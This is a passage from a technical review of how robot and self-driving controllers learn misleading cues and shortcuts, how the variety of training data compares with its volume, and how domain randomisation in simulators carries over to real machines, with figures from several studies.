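Held-out recordings cannot expose this kind of error because the misleading cue works in them too. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical result as low error in open-loop tests and poor performance in closed-loop ones.

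In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019), the misleading cue was the car's current speed. At ten frames a second, a 30-second wait at a red light gives 300 frames, of which perhaps one shows the driver pulling away. The rule "if stationary, do not accelerate" is right in the other 299, so p is about 0.3%. Recording more red lights does not change p. A controller that follows this rule stops and then fails to start again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

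Researchers trained controllers on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving and counted the test drives that failed because the car stood still without trying to move. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. In most conditions, the best overall results came from only 10 hours. Retraining the same controller from a different random start could also change its success rate in traffic by as much as 42%.

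As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed, so that it had to learn visual signs of motion such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It made almost no difference in moderate traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

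Thinning long runs of similar frames, as *BLUE* does to remove redundancy, should also weaken this cue. Cutting 300 waiting frames to about 17 would raise p from 0.3% to roughly 6%.

Researchers have since tried other ways to supply the evidence that the recordings lack. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then let it act using different subsets and kept the one that earned the most reward. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids these trials by assuming that the previous action is the misleading cue. Pfrommer and colleagues vary the starting state of each demonstration, which helps separate features that influence the expert from those that merely accompany the expert's actions. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where human demonstrators looked. For cars, *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware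 Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes two older techniques: adding images from sideways-mounted cameras, as if the car had left its path, and deliberately pushing the car off course to record how it recovers.

Larger recent datasets have reduced this sort of dependence but not removed it. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues trained driving controllers on up to 80,000 recorded scenes and then removed the other vehicles from the test scenes. This should have made driving easier, but the controllers, including those trained by reinforcement learning, left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. Performance dropped less for controllers trained on more data. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the controllers partly rely on other vehicles in the wrong way, probably because almost every training scene has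 several. Empty roads are also unfamiliar to the controllers, so the test does not identify which cue they rely on.

The researchers also used a simple classifier to read vehicle positions from the controllers' internal signals before collisions. The vehicle the controller needed to avoid stood out clearly only in about the last second, which was too late.

### How merging datasets creates shortcuts

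The general-purpose robot models described earlier learn from collections that many laboratories recorded separately. These models can learn shortcuts even from the largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, which has more than a million episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three models trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its sub-datasets. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in another sub-dataset.

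To see how the collection might produce such behaviour, they measured the variety within each sub-dataset and the separation between them. A pretrained vision network turns the first image of each episode into a list of numbers, scaled to length one, so that similar images lie close together. For two such lists x and y, the similarity is exp(−t‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical images and falls quickly with distance. Then

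diversity = 1 / (average similarity of pairs within a sub-dataset)

separation = 1 / (average similarity of pairs from different sub-datasets)

The constant t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. With t = 20, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.82 and a distance of 0.5 gives less than 0.01.

Every robot sub-dataset was far less diverse than the image collections used to train vision models. Even DROID, which was designed for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The sub-datasets look broadly alike because nearly all of them show indoor tabletops, but they formed distinct clusters with little overlap.

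Suppose one laboratory films spoons from the left and another films cans from the right. Neither dataset contains a misleading link, because the viewpoint never changes within it. After merging, the viewpoint predicts the object perfectly. Xing and colleagues measure the strength of such a link between a relevant feature u, such as the object, and an irrelevant one v, such as the viewpoint, by

link = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

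Here H is the entropy of a feature, a measure of its variety in bits, and I is the number of bits that one feature reveals about the other. For two equally large datasets that share no objects or viewpoints, this becomes

link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of both features in both datasets. With one object and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four of each, all equally common, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to a third.

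I stays at one bit however much variety each laboratory adds, because the viewpoint still identifies the laboratory that made the recording. The added variety only makes the viewpoint a poorer guide to the exact task. If both laboratories used the same viewpoints in the same proportions, the viewpoint would give no information about the object, even if each still used different objects.

Simulated experiments mostly support this. Xing and colleagues trained three models on two datasets, each pairing one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions, then tested them with the pairings swapped. At first the models relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. When the researchers widened the range of viewpoints within each dataset or moved the two ranges closer together, all three began to succeed. More varied object positions helped the two models that read instructions but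 not the one that used images alone.

They also produced a case where more variety did harm. They increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each of ten tasks its own, so each viewpoint identified a single task. One model's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

### Breaking the link on purpose

Xing and colleagues tested two remedies on a real robot arm, using the π0 model. The original training data paired one object with viewpoint A and another with viewpoint B. The first remedy added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The second used an image-generating model to redraw each recording from the opposite viewpoint. The shortcut score in the table is a human rating of how strongly the robot tended to do the task paired with that viewpoint in training, where 0 means not at all.

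| Training data | Shortcut score | Success in new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| With redrawn viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked even though the two original objects still appeared from only one viewpoint each. If each of the four combinations was equally common, the link between viewpoint and object fell only from 1 to 0.4. But the rule "viewpoint A means the first object" was now wrong in half the recordings from viewpoint A, so p rose from zero to 50%. Xing and colleagues also edited the images to swap objects between recordings, which reduced the shortcut in simulation and on the real arm. The third-object test was small, with one arm and a few objects, and they have not shown that the remedies work on a collection of a million episodes.

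Other researchers change the training method instead of the data. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) masks the parts of the image that seem unimportant. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains the model's internal signals to follow the course of the task instead of the appearance of the scene. It reports that its model loses less performance than comparable models under the camera, lighting, background and noise changes in LIBERO-Plus.

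*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that how easily robot models learn visual shortcuts varies greatly with the vision-language network they start from. The shortcuts appear in the early layers of all the models, but some models correct them later by using the instruction. The paper also proposes an extra training step that discourages reliance on visual cues, which often removed the shortcut in simulation and on real robots.

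These methods are useful when new recordings are expensive, but they also require someone to judge which features are irrelevant. For example, masking the background would not have helped the controller that went to a yellow gem instead of a red line, because the misleading colour was part of the target.

The practical rule for collecting or generating scenarios is to vary features independently. If a robot must handle several objects, viewpoints and rooms, each object should appear from several viewpoints and in several rooms, with no fixed pairings. This doesn't require recording every combination. Ten features with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations, but if a separate coin toss chooses each value, any pairing of values of two different features will appear in about 25 of 100 scenarios.

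Xing and colleagues accept that nobody can vary everything, and advise holding the less important features fixed while varying the rest. If the camera never moves, the controller cannot learn to use its position as a cue for which task to perform. The robot may still fail when someone moves the camera.

Designers can vary a cue on purpose only if they suspect that a controller might rely on it. CoinRun's generator varied the layout of every level, but its designers left the coin at the end, and the consequences became clear only when other researchers thought to move it. Xing and colleagues showed that models trained on Open X-Embodiment use shortcuts, but could not identify the particular cues.

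Automatic search reduces the need for such suspicion, within limits. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, one method made small random edits to its training levels and kept the levels with high regret. Even when every original level had the cheese in the corner, the method could teach the right goal if its edits could move the cheese elsewhere, but without such edits it had no exceptions to find.

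## Does the variety of scenarios matter more than the amount of data?

Recording a task in a new kitchen takes more effort than recording it again in the same one, because someone has to get access to the room, carry the equipment there and find a different mug. With a fixed budget, engineers must choose between recording in more places and making more recordings in each place.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured this trade-off for robot arms. They collected over 40,000 human demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot.

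### Places, objects and repetitions

The study began with two tasks. In one, the robot grasps a capped drinks bottle, tips it over a mug and puts it down on a red coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad, facing forward. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that carries a camera, so they could work in many places without a robot.

For each task, the researchers collected three sets of demonstrations. One set used 32 different objects in a single place, another used a single object in 32 places, and the last used 32 places with a different object in each. They recorded about 120 demonstrations for each object or place. They trained controllers on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects or places, using between one in 32 and all of the demonstrations. This let them vary the diversity of the data and its volume separately.

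Every test used objects or locations the controller had not trained on. A tester gave each step of the task up to three points, and the researchers rescaled the total so that a perfect score was 1. To keep testers from favouring one controller, the researchers shuffled the controllers and ran each from the same starting position without telling the tester which one was running.

Each score in the table is an average over 40 trials of pouring in which both the place and the object were new. Only variety increases down each column, and only the amount of data increases along each row.

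| Places, each with its own object | About 115 demonstrations in all | 230 | 460 | 910 | 1,820 | 3,650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.16 | | | | |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.59 | | | |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 | | |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

With 8 places, the score stopped improving at about 230 demonstrations, and using four times as many made no difference. With 1,820 demonstrations, spreading them over 32 places instead of 16 raised the score from 0.76 to 0.92. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, the score in the last row fell from 0.92 to 0.88 when the amount of data doubled, probably by chance.

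Lin and colleagues estimate that performance plateaus at roughly 50 demonstrations per place for tasks of this difficulty. They checked this with a larger set recorded in 16 places, with four objects in each. On the mouse task, the score rose from 0.29 with 64 demonstrations to 0.66 with 800, but was 0.63 with 6,400.

Controllers performed better with new objects than in new places. Those trained on eight objects scored about 0.8 on unfamiliar objects in both tasks, while those trained in eight places scored 0.69 and 0.60 in unfamiliar places. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference once there were 16. The researchers therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible and using one new object in each.

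The researchers tried this method on two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. With 32 places and about 50 demonstrations in each, the four controllers succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials in new places with new objects. Each figure comes from only 40 trials, five in each of eight places, so it could easily be ten points off. Results were also weaker in some places than the averages suggest. In one of the eight, the pouring robot succeeded in two trials out of five.

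Each controller also performs only one task with one category of object, so the results do not measure generalisation to new tasks. The household robot in *π0.5*, which performs many tasks, improved in the same way when the number of training homes increased.

### A power law through six points

The study is best known for its claim that performance follows a power law. If X is the number of training places and the gap is 1 minus the score, then

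gap = β × X^α

where α is negative. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, so every doubling of X shrinks the gap by the same proportion. A fit to the raw scores for the mouse task, using all the demonstrations, gives β = 1.26 and α = −0.68. Each doubling then multiplies the gap by 2^−0.68, or about 0.62.

| Places, each with its own object | Measured gap | Gap on the fitted line |
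|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Lin and colleagues extend this line to predict that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 places, each with its own object. They leave testing the prediction to future work.

Six points are not enough to support this estimate. If we drop the first point and refit the line, the estimate falls to about 500. If we drop the last point instead, it rises to about 9,800. The measured points also don't lie on a straight line, since the first doubling hardly reduced the gap and the last cut it by more than half. At a single place, the fitted gap is larger than 1, which is impossible.

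The formula also assumes that the gap can shrink to zero, but some errors may remain however many places the robot trains in. The researchers acknowledge this, but judged six data points too few to justify fitting a third parameter for the remaining error. None of this affects the comparison between variety and volume, which can be read directly from the scores.

### More roads in simulation

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) describe a comparable experiment for cars in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained controllers by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the same controller operate all the road users in a scene. At first the copies move almost at random. As the controller improves, so does the traffic around it, which makes the practice gradually harder without anyone designing a curriculum.

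Each scenario takes its road layout, starting positions and destinations from a nine-second recording in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A road user earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. This reward does not require normal driving, so copies that train only with each other can develop habits, such as driving very fast or squeezing through narrow gaps, that work among themselves but not with people.

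To discourage such habits, the researchers first trained a separate controller to imitate a small amount of human driving, then kept it fixed as an anchor. During self-play they minimised

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × D(anchor, controller)

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the controller's action probabilities differ from the anchor's, averaged over the situations that the controller gets into, and λ is 0.075. The anchor can be quite a poor driver. One trained on 30 minutes of human driving completed only 37% of test scenarios without an accident, while the controller that used it as an anchor completed 97%.

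The researchers then varied the number of training scenarios from 10 to 50,000 and kept the anchor and the reward the same. A full training run lasts 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, so even the larger sets allow much repetition. They tested each controller among replayed human drivers, who follow their recorded paths whatever the controller does. Because a replayed car may drive into the back of the test car, the main measure counts only collisions in which the test car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

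For controllers anchored to 30 minutes of human driving, the share of scenarios with an at-fault collision fell from 14% after training on 10 scenarios to 0.7% after training on 50,000. Controllers trained without human data also improved greatly with more scenarios. As in CoinRun and Procgen, controllers that practised repeatedly on a few scenarios did badly in new ones.

The benefit levelled off in harder traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues picked, from 10,000 held-out scenarios, the 200 in which the car's path crossed other road users' paths most often. The table shows the percentage of at-fault collisions in these scenarios.

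| Training scenarios | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2 | 34.6 |
| 100 | 29.9 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 50,000 | 4.9 | 2.6 |

Neither controller improved between 10,000 and 50,000 scenarios. The researchers note that road users interact fairly little in the nine-second recordings, so the controllers seldom practise difficult encounters. They say this is a likely reason collisions are more common in these 200 scenarios than in ordinary traffic, and it may also help explain the plateau. A controller anchored to 30 hours of human driving kept improving, from 3.5% to 2.1%, so the plateau may also depend on the anchor.

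Adding human driving data had a much smaller effect than adding scenarios. With 50,000 scenarios, the at-fault collision rate in ordinary traffic was 1.4% with 10 minutes of human driving, 0.7% with 30 minutes, 0.6% with 3 hours and 0.8% with 30 hours. The last three rates are too close to tell apart. SMART, which learns mainly by imitation, needed far more human data. Its rate fell from 12.5% with 30 minutes to 1.6% with 52 days.

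Variety in how other drivers behaved also mattered. Controllers that the researchers trained only against replayed human traffic had very few at-fault collisions in such traffic (0.2% to 0.3%), but more when copies of themselves drove the other cars (0.8% to 1.2%). Controllers trained through self-play, which exposes them to partners ranging from very poor to skilled, did well in both tests.

The experiment ran in a simulator that gives the controller the exact positions of nearby road users, so the controller never has to detect them with a camera. The test scenarios come from the same collection of recordings as the training scenarios. The experiment shows clearly that 10 or 100 road scenes are too few. We do not know how well these controllers would drive among people who react to them.

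### More hours of recorded driving

Carmakers mostly collect data by recording hours of driving wherever owners or test drivers happen to go. More hours usually cover more places and situations, so studies of this data seldom separate the effect of variety from that of volume. They do show how well a controller can perform when its developers rely on collecting data alone.

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained controllers on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded demonstrations. The largest set contained about 30,000 hours of driving. Each controller was end-to-end, meaning that a single network turned camera images and laser scans into a planned path. In open-loop tests, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's followed a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of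 −0.188. Ten times as much data therefore reduced the error by about 35%, and halving the error took about 40 times as much.

The closed-loop results did not follow this law. The researchers rebuilt 100 recorded scenes as 3D simulations and scored the controllers on five aspects of driving. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with more data. Obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly, and gains in safety and comfort slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

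Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They kept the training and test regions separate, which avoids the overlap that Poh and colleagues found in NAVSIM. They also kept the mix of road types, weather and daylight similar in every training set. They measured how far the planned position after three seconds was from the driver's actual position.

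Unlike the robot study, this one had enough data to estimate the error that remains. With the error at 16 hours set to 1, the best fit was

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × (hours)^−0.396

At 8,192 hours this gives 0.58, so 512 times as much data reduced the error by about 42%. Unlimited data of the same kind could lower it by only about four more percentage points. The researchers estimate that improving on the 8,192-hour result by 1% would take another 4,000 hours, and by 5% another 273,000 hours, or 31 years of continuous driving.

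Even those estimates may be too optimistic. Naumann and colleagues tested their forecasting method by fitting curves to the results up to 2,048 hours, then using them to predict how much data it would take to match the errors measured at 8,192 hours. The predictions were too low for driving overall (4,793 hours) and for turns (2,789 hours), and too high for lane changes (10,000 hours). These forecasts extrapolated to four times the data used to fit the curves, while the prediction of 1,191 places for the mouse task extrapolates to 37 times.

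The manoeuvres also improved at different rates. From 16 to 8,192 hours, the fitted error fell by about 42% for keeping in lane and 41% for turning, but only 30% for changing lanes. Lane keeping made up 92% of the data and lane changes 3%, so an average over all driving mostly measures how well the controller stays in its lane. Adding side cameras reduced errors in turns and lane changes by 4% to 5% but had no visible effect on that average.

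In closed-loop tests, the researchers placed the controllers in two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic and measured how far they drove before leaving the road. The distance rose with training data only up to 256 hours, then stayed at around a kilometre.

### Why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree

According to Jeon and colleagues, a 2025 technical report by Baniodeh and colleagues on motion forecasting and planning found closer agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results. In Jeon and colleagues' own closed-loop tests, imitation-trained controllers collided and left the road less often as the training set grew, following a fairly regular curve that flattened after about 20,000 scenes.

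All three studies in the table found that closed-loop gains slow down, but at very different points. The hours are converted using the average length of a recording.

| Study | Largest training set | Closed-loop test | Where gains slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 30,000 hours | 100 scenes rebuilt from recordings | About 1,500 to 5,000 hours, for safety and comfort |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Two simulated highway scenarios | 256 hours |
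| Jeon and colleagues | About 200 hours (80,000 scenes) | Replayed traffic scenes | About 50 hours (20,000 scenes) |

These points differ by a factor of up to 100, so there is no general amount of driving data after which more stops helping.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the controllers were tested. The controllers that Jeon and colleagues trained receive the positions of vehicles and roads, which have the same form in a recording and in a simulator. The controllers in the other two studies receive camera images, and simulated images never quite match real ones. A controller might drive better after more training and still make mistakes in the simulator because of this mismatch. Naumann and colleagues tried to rule this out by altering the training images to resemble the simulator's, but the plateau remained. Zheng and colleagues point out that their open-loop and closed-loop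 tests used different conditions, so their two curves are not strictly comparable.

The choice of measure also matters, because Wang and colleagues found that a smaller distance from the human path does not reliably mean better driving. Once a controller stays within a few centimetres of that path in ordinary traffic, getting closer will prevent hardly any crashes. But a mistake in a rare situation can cause a crash while barely changing the average distance.

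This cannot explain the highway result, because those scenarios consisted mostly of lane keeping. The more likely cause is the accumulation of small errors described earlier, which more recordings of careful driving do not correct. Naumann and colleagues suggest adding recoveries to the training data, such as paths that lead back to the centre of the lane after the car has nearly left the road. These would add variety that ordinary driving rarely supplies, however many hours a company records.

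### Adding the scenarios that are missing

Zheng and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the mix of scenarios. They sorted 2 million demonstrations into 23 types and chose two on which their controller did badly. One was a type of lane change involving side roads, and the other was moving from a side road onto a main road. They then put more examples of these into the training set while keeping its size constant.

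| Scenario type | Examples in training | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change involving a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Side road to main road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

Adding about 17,000 lane changes, less than 1% of the training set, reduced the error on lane changes by a third. Under the study's power law, cutting the average error by a third would take roughly eight times as much data of every type, or another 14 million demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the law describes all driving together, and individual types may scale differently. The researchers examined only two types, and only in open-loop tests. They also don't report whether the error on other types rose as their share of the data shrank.

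The researchers also tested whether a controller can handle types of scenario missing from its training data. They removed every example of steering around an obstacle on a highway and of waiting to turn, then trained on the other 21 types. With 50,000 demonstrations, the controller did clearly worse on the missing types than on similar ones included in training. With 2 million, most of that difference had gone, and it even did better on the highway obstacles than on the comparison scenarios. The training data included fast driving and cars edging around obstacles at low speed, and the controller could apparently combine the two. This is encouraging, but both missing types resembled scenarios in the training data, and the amount and variety of data increased together.

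### When variety fails to help

In the pouring task, more variety lowered the score when there were few demonstrations. With about 115 demonstrations, the score fell from 0.55 with 8 places to 0.44 with 32, where each place contributed fewer than four demonstrations. With 230 demonstrations, it fell from 0.69 to 0.58. The mouse task showed no such drop, and with the smallest amount of data its score rose from 0.40 with 8 places to 0.70 with 32. Lin and colleagues regard results from so few demonstrations as unstable, so the drop in pouring may be partly chance, but it is still a reason not to spread a very small number of demonstrations over too many places. With 460 or more demonstrations, more places never clearly reduced the score in either task.

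Variety in how people perform a task is riskier than variety in where they perform it. Suppose a van is parked in the road. Half the recorded drivers pass it with their car one metre to the left of its centre line and half pass one metre to the right (a very narrow van, but the arithmetic is the same for a wide one). A controller that plans a single path at position a, and learns by minimising the squared distance from the recordings, has an average error of

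½(a − 1)² + ½(a + 1)² = a² + 1

This is smallest when a is zero, so the controller learns to drive straight into the van. Adding more recordings of both kinds does not change the result.

Engineers deal with this problem in several ways. Naumann and colleagues told their controller which manoeuvre came next, because it could plan only one path and had no other way to determine whether the driver was about to turn. Lin and colleagues used a controller that can choose between several plausible movements instead of averaging them. They still advise people who collect demonstrations to agree on how to do the task and how long to take. They base this advice on experience, not on an experiment measuring how much it helps.

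The same researchers want the starting conditions to vary as much as possible. They tell collectors to begin each demonstration with the gripper at a different height and angle, because otherwise the controller works only from a few positions. The situations should vary, but the demonstrated response to a given situation should stay fairly consistent. Cornelisse and colleagues made a similar choice when they built their anchor. Each Waymo recording shows many drivers, but they copied only the expert driving the recording car, since the other drivers' paths are noisier and how well they drove is unknown.

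A controller also needs enough capacity to learn from varied data. Lin and colleagues trained three sizes of vision network on the same pouring demonstrations from 32 places. The smallest scored 0.66, the middle one 0.81 and the largest 0.90. All three had been pretrained on a large collection of ordinary images. Without pretraining, the largest network scored 0.03, so the demonstrations alone were far from enough to train it. Enlarging the part of the controller that produces the movements did not help, and the biggest version did slightly worse.

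Driving data gave a similar result. When Naumann and colleagues replaced their image network with one about twice the size, the controller needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the error that the smaller one had reached with 8,192, and 1,815 hours for lane changes. Much of the slowdown in improvement they had measured with the smaller network therefore came from the network, though it would have looked like a limit of the data if they had tested only one size. As far as the study shows, the larger network improved only open-loop results. In the closed-loop highway tests, both networks stopped improving at about the same point.

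Variety can be harmful if it comes in the wrong combinations. In the experiment by Xing and colleagues, ten camera viewpoints were worse than two because each was used for only one task. Pairing each new object with one new place similarly shows every object against only one background. This pairing did no visible harm, probably because each controller had only one task and the place did not indicate what to do. For a robot that learns many tasks, recording each task in its own set of homes would be a mistake, even with a large number of homes.

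## How are scenarios varied by randomising a simulator, and does the result carry over to the real world?

In a simulator, engineers can change the weight of a plate or the grip of a road with almost no effort, so they can train a controller in a slightly different world every episode. This is called domain randomisation. A controller that copes with enough of these variations may also cope with the real world, as if it were one more variation.

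### Drawing a new world for every episode

Suppose engineers want a delivery van to drive itself through narrow streets. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The engineers first build a simulator that resembles the real van and streets, and calibrate it against measurements. They then list the settings that vary or that they can't measure exactly, such as road friction, the load's mass, the delay before the brakes respond, lighting, wall texture, road layout and the behaviour of other drivers. They choose a range for each setting, perhaps 0.1 (ice) to 0.9 (very good tarmac) for friction.

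At the start of each episode, the program draws a value for every setting and keeps it until the episode ends. The learning algorithm then looks for the controller with the best average score:

best π = the π that maximises E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from ν

Here ξ is the list of settings for one episode, ν is the distribution from which the program draws them (often uniform over the ranges), R is the controller's score, and E is the average over draws. In pseudocode:

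```
choose a range [low_k, high_k] for each setting k
start with an untrained controller
repeat:
    for each setting k, draw a value from [low_k, high_k]
    build the simulated world from these values
    run the controller until the episode ends
    record its observations, actions and rewards
    adjust the controller to raise its average reward
```

The engineers then install the controller in the real van without further training. Because training optimises average performance, the controller can perform badly in rare worlds, such as one with an icy road that comes up once in a thousand episodes.

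Domain randomisation usually changes values in a world whose structure stays the same, whereas procedural generation uses rules to build the structure itself. Justesen and colleagues' generator for the dungeon game Zelda builds a maze, removes some walls at random, puts the player on an empty square, and then places the key, the exit and the enemies far from the player. The rules make every level playable, which randomly scattered walls would not guarantee. The generators for their four games can produce roughly 10⁸ levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty. Large driving simulators often combine the two methods.

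### From random textures to a robot hand

Early work randomised the appearance of simulated scenes. In 2016, Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine used only rendered scenes with highly varied appearance to train controllers that flew a small real drone indoors. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot arm to pick them up.

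In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues randomised the physics instead. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 values, including masses, friction, damping and the time between actions. The real arm succeeded in about 89% of trials, almost the same rate as in simulation. A controller trained without randomisation never succeeded on the real arm.

OpenAI combined both kinds of variation that year to train a robot hand to turn objects in its fingers. In 2019, it trained a hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and this time a program chose the range for each simulator setting. Training began with no variation. From time to time, the program set one of the settings to the edge of its range and measured how well the controller did. If the controller did well enough, the program moved that edge outwards, and if it did badly, the program moved it back. Training gradually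 became harder, and engineers didn't have to choose every range by hand.

A conventional algorithm computed the solution to the puzzle, and the hand only had to carry out the moves. In ten attempts at a difficult scramble, the best controller completed the whole sequence of moves twice and at least half of it six times. It could still make most of the moves when researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or covered it with a blanket, though neither had occurred in training.

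### Legged robots and drones

Legged robots provide some of the best evidence that controllers can transfer from simulation to conditions their designers did not simulate. In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a controller for a four-legged robot on simulated hills, steps and other hard ground. The controller used no camera, only a short history of measurements of the robot's joints and body. The real robot walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water, although the simulated ground never gave way.

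Fast drones tolerate less imprecision. Swift, a racing drone that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues presented in 2023, won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. The researchers trained its controller in simulation. They also recorded flights of the real drone, modelled how its movements and sensor readings differed from the simulated ones, and added those differences to the simulator. Because they did not try to cover every possible drone and track, Swift depended on the track looking much as it had when they collected the data.

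### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

The main practical objection to domain randomisation is that engineers have to choose the ranges without knowing exactly where reality lies. The delivery van shows what can go wrong. Suppose it can see only 10 metres ahead and must always be able to stop in that distance. If we ignore the time it takes to react, its highest safe speed is

v = √(2μgd)

where μ is the friction of the road, g is 9.81 m/s² and d is 10 metres. On a dry road with μ = 0.7, this gives 42 km/h. On ice with μ = 0.1, it gives 16 km/h.

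A controller trained on friction coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9 that cannot tell them apart has to drive at 16 km/h everywhere. If the engineers narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.9, it can drive at 36 km/h, but it then needs 50 metres to stop on ice.

A controller with memory can avoid much of this trade-off. It can press the brakes on an empty stretch of road, measure how the van responds, and choose its speed accordingly for the rest of the trip. It can learn this test without being programmed to do it, because information about the road raises its average score over many different roads. Many developers therefore use recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next. The controllers for Peng's arm and OpenAI's hand both had this kind of memory.

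Widening the ranges automatically keeps engineers from starting with worlds so varied that the controller learns nothing. But the program widens a range according to how well the controller does in simulation, so engineers can only find out whether the range has reached the real value or gone far past it by measuring the real machine.

### When does theory limit the loss?

Chen and colleagues turn the argument about memory into a mathematical guarantee. They treat the simulator as a set of M worlds, one of which behaves exactly like reality, though nobody knows which. They define the gap between simulation and reality as the best achievable score in the real world minus the trained controller's score there. They also assume that training finds the controller with the highest possible average score over all M worlds, which actual training only approximates.

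Part of the proof bounds the trained controller's loss in the real world. Suppose some controller, perhaps one that first works out which world it is in, never loses more than C compared with the best possible score in each world. The trained controller has the best average, so its average loss is also at most C. Its losses over the M worlds then add up to at most M × C, and none of them can be negative, so its loss in the real world is also at most M × C.

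Chen and colleagues then construct a controller with a small C. For an episode of H steps, they obtain

gap ≤ constant × D × √(M³ H log(MH))

where D limits how long the controller needs, on average, to get from any state to any other. Apart from the logarithm, an episode that is 100 times as long allows only ten times as much total loss, so the loss per step falls to a tenth. The controller pays for finding out about its world and then benefits for the rest of the episode. If any two worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, the total loss grows even more slowly. Without memory, the loss per step need not shrink at all in the worst case.

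D is finite only if the controller can recover from its mistakes. A robot arm that reaches for the wrong place can usually move back, but a van that skids into a wall while testing its brakes cannot go back and try again. Chen and colleagues prove that when recovery isn't possible, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the episode, the worst possible rate. The guarantee is therefore of little use for crashes, the failures that matter most in driving.

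When settings vary continuously, the program will almost never draw the exact real world, so it has to draw nearby worlds often enough. If a share p of the draws lie within distance ε of reality, the limit becomes

gap ≤ C/p + Lε

where L measures how strongly the controller's score depends on the settings. This puts a price on wide ranges. Suppose that engineers double the ranges of ten independent settings and the new parts are all far from reality. Then p falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, and the first term grows at least 1,024-fold. This is a limit on the worst case and does not mean that performance will drop that much, but it is a good reason to measure what can be measured and to randomise the rest.

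### GIGAFLOW

The largest driving example is GIGAFLOW, a simulator that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It trains copies of one controller by self-play, without any human driving data, and varies almost everything about their world:

| Part of the world | How it varies |
|---|---|
| Roads | 128 stretched, skewed and mirrored variants of eight maps |
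| Traffic | 1 to 150 road users with random starting points and destinations |
| Size of a road user | 0.8 to 7 metres long and 0.8 to 3 metres wide |
| Response to steering and throttle | 0.8 to 1.25 times the standard response |
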